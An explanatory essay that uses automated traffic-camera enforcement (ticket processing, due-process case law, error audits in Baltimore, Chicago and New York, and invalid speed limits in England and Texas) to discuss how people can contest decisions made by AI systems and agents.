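# Contestability and due process in automated enforcement: what traffic cameras teach about AI decision systems

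## How an automated fine is made, and what due process asks of it

Automated traffic enforcement uses machines to detect and punish driving violations, with little or no involvement from a police officer at the roadside. Speed cameras and red-light cameras are its most familiar forms. Oregon's legislature authorised speed cameras in Portland in 1995, and by March 2021 some form of speed camera enforcement was legal in 21 US states, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023). *Automated Road Traffic Enforcement*, by the criminologist Adam Snow (2017), found that cameras accounted for more than 90 per cent of the speeding penalties that police issued in Britain in 2015.

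Traffic cameras have left a long record of automated accusations against ordinary people, some of them wrong. Public bodies and companies now use AI systems to make decisions about benefits, medical care and work, where a mistake does far more harm than a wrongful fine. Contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong, is important in both settings.

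### One ticket, step by step

Suppose a car passes a school at 38 mph where the limit is 25. A sensor measures the speed, and software compares it with the enforcement threshold, which is the limit plus a margin. The margin is a policy choice. Pittsville Police's *What Are Automated Speed Enforcement Systems?* gives 12 mph for that Maryland town, while the City of Minneapolis's *Traffic safety camera warnings and citations* gives 10. The car exceeds both thresholds, so the camera photographs it and the system stores the images with the speed, time and place. This stored event is a flag, a possible violation that the machine has marked but no person has yet confirmed.

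The first people to look at a flag often work for the vendor, the private company that supplies or runs the equipment. In Manteca, California, the vendor Verra Mobility screens each red-light event and obtains the registered owner's details from the state's motor vehicle department, according to the city. A careful reviewer checks that only one vehicle was in the detection zone when the sensor took its reading, that the number plate is legible, that all the photographs show the same car, and that the law allowed a camera at that place and hour. The federal *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* also advises programmes to record why they reject a flag, because a run of rejections can point to a faulty machine.

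A public official then reviews the case. In Portsmouth, Virginia, according to the city's leaflet *Automated School Zone Photo Speed Enforcement* (2023), a police officer inspects the images after the contractor does and signs a statement on the citation that the vehicle was breaking the law. The signature turns the flag into an accusation, although the officer did not see the car in person.

The programme then posts a notice. In Connecticut, it has 14 days to do so after identifying an in-state owner, according to the State of Connecticut's *Fines and Penalties*. The federal agencies recommend that a notice give the measured speed and the speed limit, the exact place and time, the law at issue, the fine, a photograph of the car and its plate, and instructions for requesting a hearing. They also recommend allowing at least 30 days to respond.

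The owner can pay, deny having driven, or dispute the violation itself. In Connecticut, an owner starts a dispute by sending in a coupon. Denying having driven can take more work. Montgomery County, Maryland, requires a sworn letter, sent by certified mail with all the supporting evidence. Some jurisdictions treat silence as an admission. Jo Ellen Nott, in *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* (2026), objects that this arrangement leaves the motorist to notice the machine's mistake, collect the proof and wait for a review.

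If the owner asks for a hearing, an administrative hearing officer or a judge decides the case. The federal agencies call it good practice to send someone to speak for the programme, possibly an expert from the vendor. That person's task includes explaining the technology and vouching for its reliability, and the agencies suggest a script. The owner has no equivalent representative unless they hire one. An owner who loses may be able to appeal, usually to a court, on terms that local law sets.

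### Why so many programmes chose a civil penalty

In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed an offence, and a conviction can bring a criminal record or jail. A civil penalty is closer to a debt owed to a public body, and the authority usually has to show only that the violation more likely than not took place. Many camera laws add owner liability, which makes the registered owner responsible for a violation unless the owner shows that someone else was driving.

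California has both approaches. Manteca's red-light cameras photograph the driver, and police compare the face with the owner's licence photograph. If they cannot identify the driver, they issue no citation. Oakland's speed cameras, which began issuing tickets in March 2026, do not need to capture the driver's face. The city mails a "notice of violation" to the registered owner, and the City of Oakland's *Detailed Explanation of Speed Tickets* classifies the fine as a civil penalty, "not criminal".

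The civil form is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Identifying drivers is slow and often fails. In some places that held the driver liable, programmes reportedly threw out up to 20 per cent of recorded violations because the driver in the photograph and the registered owner were of different sexes. Windscreen glare and motorcycle helmets prevented other identifications. Owner liability removes this step, so a programme can send more notices and send them sooner.

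In return, the penalties tend to be lighter. Of six US cities in a 2015 survey reproduced in the *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide*, the four with owner liability charged no more than $300, and New York charged a flat $50. Portland, which pursued drivers, charged up to $1,150. Denver also pursued drivers but charged no more than $80, so the pattern is loose. The fines usually carry no licence points either. The City of Fort Collins' *Camera Radar* page gives Colorado's threshold for points as 25 mph over the limit, beyond which the driver faces six points and a compulsory court appearance.

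Under this bargain, a wealthy owner can pay and go on speeding, and a person who shares a car with relatives may have to pay fines for their driving. Cameras can support either criminal or civil enforcement. British police use them to enforce speeding as a criminal offence, which most drivers settle out of court, while councils there issue civil charges for parking and bus lanes.

### Notice, a chance to answer, an impartial decider

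Classifying a fine as civil reduces the protections around it, but due process still applies. The US Constitution forbids government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and a fine takes property. Due process is the procedure an authority owes a person before or after taking something away. It has three core parts: notice of what the authority intends and why, a chance to answer, and a decision-maker with no stake in the result. For a camera ticket, the letter provides notice, the hearing provides the chance to answer, and the hearing officer makes the decision. The police officer who approved the citation could not serve as the hearing officer because that officer has already taken a side.

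How much procedure each part requires depends on the case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City could not stop a person's welfare payments without first holding a hearing close to a trial, where the person could confront witnesses, followed by a written statement of reasons. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *Contestability* that the Court required the hearing to be oral because most recipients could neither write an effective legal submission nor afford to hire someone to write one.

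Six years later the Court declined to extend that hearing to disability benefits, and in doing so set out the test that American courts still use. A state agency had sent a disabled worker named Eldridge a questionnaire, collected medical reports, told him by letter that he seemed to have recovered, and invited further evidence. He disagreed in writing and lost his benefits anyway. He could have had a hearing afterwards; he claimed a right to one before. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, told courts to weigh three factors:

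- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first, Powell reasoned that Eldridge would receive back pay if he won, so only his income during the wait was at stake, and that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. On the second, he thought medical reports could be judged well enough on paper. The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, citing reversal rates that ranged from 3.3 per cent overall to 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions. Powell gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. He was right to be wary, because the high figure covers only people who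 kept appealing, while the low one treats the decision as correct whenever someone gave up.

The wait for a final decision was more than a year. Justice William Brennan pointed out in his dissent that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the family was sleeping in one bed.

The same test favours a cheap procedure for a $50 ticket, with notice by post and a hearing for those who ask. The private interest is small and the city can refund it, although the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Fine-Based Automatic Traffic Enforcement (ATE)* lists further fees, licence suspension, warrants and even jail as possible consequences for those who cannot pay in time. A photograph and a speed reading, like an X-ray, are easier to assess on paper than a witness's honesty. A full hearing for every ticket would probably cost the government more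 than the fine brings in. Vehicle owners are also better placed than Eldridge was in one respect, because they ordinarily keep the money until the case is over.

When a monthly benefit is cut off, the first factor quickly gains weight, because rent falls due during the wait and back pay does not undo an eviction. Whether the hearing must come before the benefit stops depends heavily on how little the recipient has to live on, which is how the Court could require a prior hearing for welfare but not for disability benefits.

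### From hearings to software

The legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that this test goes wrong when software makes the decisions. One reading of *Mathews*, which she takes from Judge Richard Posner, is that procedure should minimise the combined cost of errors and of preventing them. On that reading an extra safeguard is worth having when

*p* × *L* > *c*

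where *p* is the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision, *L* the loss from one, and *c* the safeguard's cost per case. Take some invented numbers. An expert examination of a camera's software costs $50,000, and repairing the fault it finds would lower the chance of a wrong $50 fine by two percentage points. To the one motorist at the hearing this is worth a dollar, so a court would refuse it. But the repaired software will go on to process other tickets. Over 100,000 of them the repair prevents 2,000 wrong fines, worth $100,000. A court that looks at a single case counts the whole cost of the expert and almost none of the benefit.

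Citron's other complaints concern the hearing itself. Benefit systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each result, so their letters could not properly explain why people's benefits had stopped. Hearing officers also tend to trust computers, a habit known as automation bias. Courts assessing impartiality miss this bias because they look for personal or financial ties. Programmers also alter rules when they translate them into code. For example, Colorado's system had caseworkers ask whether homeless applicants were "beggars", which no federal or state policy called for.

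She wrote about government agencies. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) extended the argument to private companies, to which the constitutional guarantee mostly does not apply. American proposals for regulating AI had concentrated on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban want those and also an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process and adapted to decisions made quickly and in bulk. Neither seems able to replace the other, because an audit may show that two per cent of decisions are wrong without identifying whose, and a successful appeal may help one person without correcting the underlying fault.

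### What contestability is, and what it is often mistaken for

An explanation tells a person why a decision was made, but it may not help anyone check whether the decision was correct. In *Beyond Explanation*, Matthew Stewart (2026) gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows the reason for the decision but has no way to check the number. A speeding notice can have the same problem. "38 mph in a 25 mph zone" fully explains the fine, but the driver can't tell from it whether the sensor measured the car in the next lane.

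Contestability also differs from recourse, which is advice on getting a better result next time, such as telling a driver to slow down. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the two by their starting assumptions. Offering recourse means treating the decision as right, while contesting it starts from the possibility that it is wrong. The paper's grounds for reversal include false information about the person and overlooked evidence that would have outweighed the rest. In traffic enforcement, a misread number plate is an example of the first, and proof that a police officer waved the car through a red light would be an example of the second.

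In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) separate evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they require a person to show only the first. That seems the sensible standard for someone who has a letter and two photographs. However, their definition covers only the information a person receives, and Stewart lists several other reasons that information can be useless: there may be no forum to take it to, the forum may have no standards for deciding, or a person may win and find that nobody corrects the record. Full contestability therefore also requires a forum, standards for deciding, and correction of the record when a person wins.

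Human oversight also differs from contestability, which begins with the affected person. The officer who signs the citation can stop a bad ticket, but the officer acts for the issuing side and before the owner has heard about it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that oversight requires a point at which a person can halt the system, whereas contestability relies on an audit record from which someone can later reconstruct what happened. Adding a human reviewer can even make a challenge harder because, as Huang and Grote observe, the affected person then has to understand both the machine's output and how the reviewer interpreted it.

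An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps. For example, it might collect a claimant's medical records, read the benefit rules, compare the two and issue a letter. It makes a consequential decision about a person when its result changes what that person receives, owes or may do, and takes effect unless someone intervenes. Refusing a benefit, rejecting a job application and closing an account all qualify, but drafting a summary for a caseworker who then reads the file and decides for herself does not. If the caseworker only clicks "approve", the agent has in effect made the decision, whoever's name is on the letter. A speed camera only compares a measured speed with a threshold, while an agent may also choose which documents to open and how to read an ambiguous rule. A person who wants to challenge the result may therefore need to know about a document the agent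 never opened.

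## Measuring how often the system is wrong

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* the Court had to weigh the risk of a wrong decision without a reliable figure for it. People who run or judge a camera programme often lack one too. They need the error rate, which is the share of issued decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone challenged them. City officials, a vendor and outside auditors in Baltimore have put forward four such figures since 2012, ranging from a quarter of one per cent to more than ten per cent, each measuring something different.

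### Baltimore's four figures

The vendor Xerox State and Local Solutions ran Baltimore's 83 speed cameras in 2012, and each ticket cost the owner $40. That year the *Baltimore Sun* revealed that at least seven of the cameras were fining drivers who had not been speeding. Xerox admitted to only five faulty cameras, according to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014), and the city put the error rate at "one-quarter of one percent". Xerox put the rate for its five cameras at 5.2 per cent. If those five issued an average number of tickets, their errors alone would make the overall rate about 0.3 per cent, so the city's claim could be right only if the other 78 cameras made almost no mistakes.

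In February 2013 the city hired the consulting firm URS to check tickets issued while Xerox ran the cameras. URS delivered its findings in April. Within a week of reviewing them, the city shut down the cameras, which a different company was running by then, but it did not publish the high error rate. *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014) disclosed it the following January. The city's chief lawyer had argued that releasing the audit would breach a settlement with Xerox, in which the city agreed to pay $2.3 million for old invoices and to keep related documents confidential.

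The auditors made a rough check on the radar by looking at how far the car had moved between each ticket's two photographs, taken a moment apart. In half a second a car covers about one car length at 20 mph and two at 40 mph. According to *Maryland*, an account of the audit on the camera-critical site TheNewspaper.com, URS examined the first 26 or so tickets from each of 37 cameras after 15 May 2012, 933 in all. It judged 10.6 per cent of them wrong and another 25.6 per cent questionable, and could confirm the rest. Twelve cameras had no errors, but 45 per cent of the tickets from one on Eastern Avenue were wrong, as were 58 per cent from one on Loch Raven Boulevard. The auditors suggested causes including photographs that showed more than one vehicle, tickets sent to the wrong vehicle's owner, and badly positioned cameras.

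The large "questionable" group probably reflects the limits of the test. Overstating a car's speed by 3 mph adds only about two feet to the distance it should have travelled between photographs. The error rate in the sample could therefore be from 10.6 per cent, if every questionable ticket was correct, to 36.2 per cent, if none was.

*Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (Baltimore Mayor's Office, 2014) dismissed the audit as "inconclusive". According to Baltimore Fishbowl's *You May Go Cross-Eyed Trying to Figure This One Out*, Mayor Stephanie Rawlings-Blake also said that URS was not qualified to do a complete review and that she trusted Xerox's audit of itself more. The complaint about qualifications is hard to take seriously, because that same month the city agreed to pay URS another $237,000 to monitor its cameras.

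The sample has more serious weaknesses. URS took about the same number of tickets from each camera, so a camera that issued few tickets counted for as much as one that issued many. It also took consecutive tickets rather than random ones and left out 46 cameras. Broadwater and Calvert's headline estimate of 70,000 wrong tickets, worth $2.8 million, has the same weaknesses because it applies the sample's 10 per cent error rate to the roughly 700,000 tickets of fiscal year 2012.

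If the city's claimed error rate of a quarter of one per cent were right, the auditors should have found two or three wrong tickets in 933, but they found about 99. Assuming every camera issued the same number of tickets, the overall error rate would be 4.7 per cent even if the 46 unchecked cameras never made a mistake, almost twenty times what the city had said.

The last figure, 2.9 per cent, comes from the city's transport department and covers the ten months to April 2018, when American Traffic Solutions was supplying the flags. The Baltimore Department of Audits' *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System* criticised the transport department for keeping no reports of erroneous violations. The transport department disagreed and produced a count of 24,237 out of 810,606. Of these, 24,226 were flags that police and city staff had rejected before a ticket was issued,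 although TheNewspaper.com reported the count under the headline *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*. The other 11 came from the programme's ombudsman, who handles complaints about tickets already issued. The count therefore gives a fair idea of how many flags the reviewers rejected, but shows almost nothing about how many wrong tickets they missed.

The auditors did not accept the 2.9 per cent figure either. The department's count did not use the definition in Maryland law, under which an erroneous violation is a flag that is inaccurate for a technical reason within the vendor's control. The vendor owes damages if such flags exceed 5 per cent in a year. The auditors also could not say how well the cameras were working, because the first annual calibration took place after the audit period ended.

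### Why cancelled tickets are a poor measure

A city already knows how many tickets its hearing officers cancel, so it is tempting to treat that number as the number of errors. But a wrong ticket reaches the count only if the owner challenges it and wins:

errors found = wrong tickets × share of them challenged × share of those won

Suppose Baltimore did issue 70,000 wrong tickets out of 700,000. Assume also, purely for illustration, that owners challenged 5 per cent of the wrong tickets and won 60 per cent of those challenges. Then

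70,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 2,100

The city would have cancelled 2,100 tickets, or 0.3 per cent of the total, and left the other 67,900 wrong ones in force. An official who counted only the cancelled tickets as errors would report an error rate about thirty times too low.

From 2007 to 2013, Chicago issued 4.1 million red-light camera tickets. Owners challenged 4.6 per cent of them (the contest rate) and won 9.6 per cent of those challenges (the overturn rate), according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014). Hearing officers therefore cancelled about 0.44 per cent of all tickets. The hearing records are consistent with very different error rates. If people with wrong tickets challenged them at the same rate as everyone else and always won, 9.6 per cent of tickets were wrong. If half of the people with wrong tickets challenged them and always won,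 less than 1 per cent were wrong.

Hearing officers also cancel tickets that the city considers valid, so the number of cancellations is not a safe minimum for the number of errors either. Some officers in Chicago dismissed cases in which the recorded yellow light had lasted slightly under three seconds, which the city regarded as within tolerance. A change in the overturn rate is also ambiguous. Chicago's rose from 8.0 per cent for tickets issued in 2007 to 12.1 per cent for those issued in 2012, while the contest rate fell from 5.5 to 4.0 per cent. A larger share of tickets may have been wrong, or people with hopeless cases may have stopped contesting them.

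### Rechecking a random sample

Measuring the error rate requires a random sample of all the tickets a programme has issued, including those that people paid without complaint. People who do not work for the vendor then recheck each ticket, preferably against evidence other than the original reading. URS's photographs provided such evidence because they gave an estimate of speed independent of the radar.

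The lower the error rate being claimed, the more tickets an auditor has to check. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tickets are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tickets without an error, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.25 per cent therefore takes about 1,200 tickets without an error. If one ticket is wrong, the auditor needs a sample of about 1,900 with no other errors.

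The same rule applies to Baltimore's twelve error-free cameras. A camera with 26 clean tickets could still be wrong about 11 per cent of the time, so URS's samples were far too small to show that a camera was accurate. They were large enough to show that the one at Loch Raven Boulevard was unreliable. Its 58 per cent error rate is about 15 tickets out of 26, which is compatible with a true rate between about 40 and 75 per cent.

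Results for each camera matter because an average can hide a very bad device. To calculate the overall error rate, an auditor who samples equally from every camera, as URS did, needs to weight each camera's rate by the number of tickets it issued. Suppose one camera issues 9,000 tickets with 1 per cent wrong and another issues 1,000 with 50 per cent wrong. The plain average of the two rates is 25.5 per cent, but only 590 of the 10,000 tickets, or 5.9 per cent, are wrong.

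Checking 1,200 tickets from each of 83 cameras would mean almost 100,000 checks. Checking 60 from each would mean about 5,000, and would very probably expose any camera that was wrong more than one time in twenty. Baltimore agreed to pay URS $278,000 for work that included its audit. When Maryland legislators considered making independent audits compulsory, Montgomery County used that price to estimate that quarterly audits would cost it more than $1.1 million a year, according to the Maryland General Assembly. Baltimore had earlier put the cost of an audit at $100,000. Even $278,000 is only about 1 per cent of the $28 million in fines that Baltimore's tickets carried in fiscal 2012.

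Errors can also concentrate in one group of vehicles. *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight* reports that Xerox told the city's inspector general that trucks with large flat backs could produce radar readings far above their real speed when a camera stood at certain angles. If one ticket in fifty goes to such a truck, a random sample of 1,200 tickets contains about 24 of those tickets, too few to show much about their error rate. The auditor therefore has to draw extra tickets from that group and report the results separately.

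Rechecking tickets one at a time misses some faults. On the first day of Baltimore's relaunched programme in 2017, the vendor submitted a file of violations twice, and 962 people received duplicate tickets (Associated Press, *New speed camera vendor issues $39K in duplicate tickets in Baltimore*, 2017). Each duplicate would have passed a check of its photographs, so an auditor could find the error only by comparing tickets with one another.

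### Chicago's ticket spikes

Reporters at the *Chicago Tribune* charted the daily ticket count of every red-light camera in the city since 2007 and looked for sudden changes, according to Government Technology's *Red Light Cameras Tag Thousands for Undeserved Tickets*. One camera that had averaged 1.3 tickets a day issued about 56 a day for 17 days in the summer of 2013. At the 12 intersections with the most striking spikes, the reporters counted more than 13,000 questionable tickets.

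City officials had not noticed any of this, although the city's contract required the vendor, Redflex, to look for anomalies every day. City staff checked the ten busiest and ten quietest cameras each month and concentrated on the quiet ones, because they thought their job was to keep the equipment running.

There had been signs of a problem in the appeals at 119th and Halsted. Owners appealed 242 of the 1,717 tickets issued there during a spike in 2011, about one in seven, and won 45 per cent of those appeals, mostly because the car had stopped. Contest and overturn rates don't measure error, but a sharp rise in both at a single camera is a good reason to inspect it.

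The inspector general's review found that the city could identify a likely cause at only three of the 12 intersections, and the causes had little in common. A Chicago camera began recording when an approaching car exceeded a set speed, normally 15 mph. At 119th and Halsted, the setting dropped as low as 5 mph for about seven weeks, which produced 1,618 additional tickets. Many of those drivers may have broken the law by rolling through a right turn, but the camera would not normally have recorded them. A technician inspected the camera during the spike and noted no problem with the setting.

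At the Kimball-Lincoln-McCormick intersection, the detector in the right-turn lane had been broken for years, and the spikes that reporters found suspicious came on the few days when it worked. A newer system later recorded about 32 violations a day in that lane, compared with an average of 4 under the old one. The inspector general estimated that the old system missed up to 45,444 violations over 1,623 days. At the remaining location, a damaged traffic signal had probably led drivers to run the light. At one intersection where the *Tribune* had also suspected erratic yellow lights, the inspector general found that the signal simply had one timing for traffic going straight and another for right turns.

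The other nine spikes remained unexplained, partly because Redflex had stored some maintenance records on computers at the intersections, and Xerox, which took over in 2014, wiped the drives to reuse them. The city wrote to 15,885 people offering a recheck, and 3,285 asked for one. Of the 3,097 cases that reviewers had finished, 126 led to refunds, according to Illinois Policy's *Wrongful red-light tickets left unexplained as City Hall offers few refunds*. This 4 per cent refund rate is not the error rate of the spikes, because the city rechecked tickets only for people who asked.

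Chicago and its new vendor have since built a warning system that compares each camera's daily count with its average over the previous 60 days. This should catch a setting that changes overnight. It would do little to catch a camera that had been wrong since installation, because the faulty count would match its average.

### Wrong tickets and missed violations

A false positive is a ticket for a violation that did not happen, and a false negative is a real violation that the system misses or dismisses, as in Chicago's turning lane. Auditors have to look for the two kinds of error in different places, and they often look for only one kind.

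New York City issued 5.7 million speed camera notices in 2022. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) examined a random sample of 195 of the 424,528 camera flags that the vendor, Verra Mobility, had rejected over about six weeks. Verra had wrongly rejected 12 of them, including five for garbage trucks that its reviewers had excused under criteria meant for bus lanes. It had no records to justify rejecting another 11. The auditors estimated the lost revenue at around $865,500, but warned that their samples could not be projected to the whole programme.

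The auditors also concluded that the city issued its notices accurately, but the methods they list do not include rechecking issued notices. They examined calibration certificates for 50 cameras and confirmed the location of 100, and neither check would reveal that a well-calibrated camera had photographed the wrong car. City staff review every flag that Verra accepts, but the auditors did not test how many mistakes the staff miss. Their numbers therefore measure only false negatives among cars that the cameras had flagged.

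Money helps to explain the imbalance. An auditor can multiply missed violations by $50 and report a loss to the city, but a wrong ticket that the owner pays is recorded as revenue. Contracts can create the same bias. Montgomery County's contract requires that, after some exclusions, 90 per cent of the activity its cameras capture result in usable tickets. The Montgomery County Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Automated Traffic Enforcement Unit’s Oversight of Speed Camera Functionality* (2025) estimated the actual share at 44 per cent in 2023 and calculated that the county had overpaid by about $2.5 million. A wrong ticket that nobody notices would raise that share. Chicago's contracts did test for false positives by requiring that at least 85 per cent, and later 90 per cent, of the flags a vendor accepted pass a second review, but this test counts only the mistakes that the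 second reviewer catches.

Claims about a camera's accuracy are also easy to misread because the share of law-abiding drivers it wrongly flags can be much smaller than the share of its tickets that are wrong. Suppose 100,000 cars pass a camera and 1,000 are speeding. The camera catches 900 of the speeders and wrongly flags 99 of the other 99,000 cars, or one in a thousand. Its maker could fairly say that it treats 99.9 per cent of law-abiding drivers correctly. Yet if reviewers approve every flag, 99 of the 999 tickets are wrong, or almost 10 per cent.

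Now suppose the camera deters speeding and the number of speeders falls to 500. It catches 450 of them and still flags about 100 innocent drivers, so the error rate rises to 18 per cent even though the camera has not changed. Ticketing does fall this much in practice. In New York the average fixed camera site went from 123 notices a day in 2014 to fewer than 10 in 2022, and in Baltimore, which now has more than 150 speed cameras, fines fell by 30 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to NYU Tandon's *Speed cameras across Baltimore are issuing fewer tickets*. A programme that measured its error rate when the cameras were new would need to measure it again once drivers had slowed down.

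## Checking that the rule is valid and correctly written into the software

An auditor who rechecks the speeds and number plates on a sample of tickets will pass every ticket from a road whose speed limit has no legal force. The sensor may have measured each car correctly, but none of the drivers broke the law. The same audit can miss wrongful tickets from a road with misleading signs, or from a camera whose software applies a different rule from the one in the statute. These faults tend to affect every ticket from a site, so one administrative mistake can produce more wrong fines than a faulty radar.

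### Limits without legal force

In England, a traffic authority changes a speed limit by making a traffic order, a legal document that sets the new limit and defines where it applies. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's main roads, made a temporary order for part of the A20 near Sidcup because water was collecting on the road. The order took effect on 18 October 2023 and cut the limit from 70 mph to 40 mph, according to the Metropolitan Police. Average-speed cameras enforced it for about a year. While the order was still in force, KentOnline reported more than 60,000 prosecution notices.

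A court has since found the A20's 40mph limit invalid, according to BriefTea's *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt*, a short digest of a GB News story from 2 November 2026. Each £100 fine came with three penalty points, and some drivers faced losing their licences or jobs. The digest doesn't name the court or give its reasons, so the ruling is weak evidence about exactly what went wrong.

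The objections to the order are better documented. A motion in the London Assembly's *A20 Independent Investigation* (2025) listed allegations that TfL had not published the order on its website and that the officer named on it did not appear in the audit record. The mayor, Sadiq Khan (2025), replying in *London Assembly (Plenary) Meeting 13 February 2025*, wrote that flooding had created a serious risk of collisions and that TfL's traffic orders team was looking into the other points. Flooding is a good reason to lower a speed limit, but it doesn't show whether TfL made the order properly.

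John Dunlop, a driver, argued at Bromley magistrates' court in August 2025 that no member of the public could have read the order that made his driving an offence. A TfL manager, Gerard O'Toole, agreed under questioning that a traffic order can criminalise previously legal conduct, but testified that TfL had no statutory duty to publish temporary orders and had advertised the change in two local newspapers. The judge adjourned the case until November, according to a *Telegraph* report that ZigZagZog (2025) reposted as *Victory for driver fighting speeding charge* on a legal advice forum. Dunlop's case may or may not be the one behind the 2026 ruling.

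Campaigners responded to the ruling by asking Khan to prove that £6 million in fines was lawful (Weston, 2026, *'This could not be simpler'*). The London Assembly's *A20 temporary speed limits need investigating* repeated the call for an independent inquiry that same week. An authority could have answered the campaigners in an afternoon if it had filed the order, the proof of publication and proof of the signing officer's powers together before switching on the cameras.

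Other English and Welsh cases show more definitely how a posted speed limit can lack legal force. On another stretch of the A20, at Dover, a judge at Folkestone magistrates' court ruled a speed limit order invalid because its wording was ambiguous. The fault lasted from June 2015 until the authorities corrected the wording that December, and the judge thought his decision could apply to more than 1,600 cases, according to BBC News' *A20 Dover speeding driver fines ruled unlawful*. In Flintshire, two drivers pleaded guilty to exceeding 30 mph before anyone discovered that the necessary order was not in place and that the legal limit was 60 mph, as Mr Justice Richards recounts in *Pownall & Rodber, R (on the application of) v Flintshire Magistrates Court*. Even a guilty plea is therefore poor evidence that a penalty was correct, because drivers tend to assume that the sign shows the legal limit.

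An order can also be clearly drafted and published but still unlawful because of its purpose. In 2024 the London borough of Croydon made six permanent orders closing roads to through traffic, and used cameras to fine drivers who entered without a permit. In *Lawrence v Croydon* (2026), Mr Justice Pepperall held that the council had made the orders for the illegitimate purpose of raising revenue, according to Local Government Lawyer. The evidence included the mayor's public comments. The council chose not to appeal, and its *Statement on Low Traffic Neighbourhoods (LTNs)* (2026) invited drivers to request refunds. Nine months after the ruling, the council had repaid 8.5 per cent of the money from the fines, according to *Perry sitting on £6.5m of drivers' cash from unlawful LTN fines* (Downes, 2026).

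In Bexar County, Texas, the whole speed-camera programme lacked legal authority. County commissioners voted in June 2026 to begin refunding drivers who had paid its tickets, after the state attorney general deemed the system unlawful. Officials were by then asking how it had been allowed to operate, according to Medel (2026), in *Bexar County to pay back tickets issued through unlawful speed-camera system*. Before the county bought the service, someone needed to check whether a statute let Texas counties fine drivers by camera, because testing the cameras could not have shown this.

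### Valid limits with bad signs

A limit can be lawful even when drivers cannot learn it from the signs. Philadelphia refunded over $1.2 million to more than 12,000 drivers, about $100 each, who had received camera fines where the signs were defective.

English law treats the order and the signs as separate questions. New Law Journal's *Road traffic* (2007) reports that in *Coombe v DPP* (2006), the High Court held that a court may convict a driver of speeding only if the signs could reasonably be expected to show the limit in time for the driver to slow down to it. The signs do not have to be perfect, however. In *Wawrzynczyk v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Constabulary* (2000), they suggested that a temporary limit covered a longer stretch of road than it did, but the court upheld the conviction because the driver had been speeding on the part where the limit applied.

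Both questions came up in Sidcup. An "unauthorised party", in TfL's words, had put up a 50 mph sign inside the 40 mph zone. The Metropolitan Police refused to waive the penalties and maintained that the sign did not affect enforcement of the average speed, as BBC News reported in *A20 drivers will not have penalties waived*. The force calculated that correct signs covered 78 per cent of the enforced stretch and that the stray sign affected the last 22 per cent. If those are shares of the distance, a driver who obeyed every sign would have averaged

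1 ÷ (0.78/40 + 0.22/50) ≈ 42 mph

With even a small tolerance, the cameras would not have flagged that driver, which supports the police position. The calculation is less reassuring for regular commuters, who may have remembered the 50 mph sign from the day before and driven the whole stretch at that speed.

Another complaint was about the size of the temporary signs. *Thousands of drivers could receive compensation for faulty road traffic sign* (Visavadia, 2025) reports that Thomas Turrell, a member of the London Assembly, claimed they were 450 mm wide when regulations required 900 mm. TfL strongly denied this. Measuring each sign and keeping a dated photograph of it would have settled the dispute at the start.

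Jamie Foster collected 12 penalty points on the road within seven days. BBC News reported in *Driver avoids six-month ban over 'inadequate' sign* that magistrates banned him for 28 days, when he could have received six months, after hearing that the signs were "inadequate". A police officer who stops a speeding driver warns them about the limit immediately, but a camera's warning comes by post, so a commuter who has misread a sign can repeat the mistake several times before the first letter arrives.

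Contradictory signs can also invalidate a penalty that does not involve speed. In September 2026 a tribunal cancelled a £160 fine at a turning in Putney because two council signs contradicted each other. *Tribunal cancels £160 Putney Embankment fine over contradictory signs* (Putney.news, 2026) reports that the council was adding cameras there at the time. More cameras at such a turning would produce more fines with the same defect, even if the photographs were clear. The important evidence was a picture of both signs from the driver's seat, which a camera aimed at number plates does not take.

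### A tenth of a second in Chicago

Chicago's minimum yellow light was three seconds. A yellow recorded at 2.95 seconds may come from a signal controller correctly set to 3.0, because small electrical variations can make the measured light slightly shorter. Whether that yellow meets the minimum depends on how the city reads the rule. It could treat three seconds as the required setting, with a tolerance for measurement, or as the least time a driver must actually get.

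The city lowered the minimum yellow-light time for issuing a ticket without telling drivers. Under its first vendor, Redflex, the programme rejected violations flagged by the cameras if the recorded yellow was shorter than 3.0 seconds. When Xerox took over in 2014, the city had the programme accept violations with yellows of 2.9 seconds or longer. The inspector general's 2014 review found that this change produced about 77,000 additional tickets, worth $7.7 million. The city agreed to return to the 3.0-second minimum.

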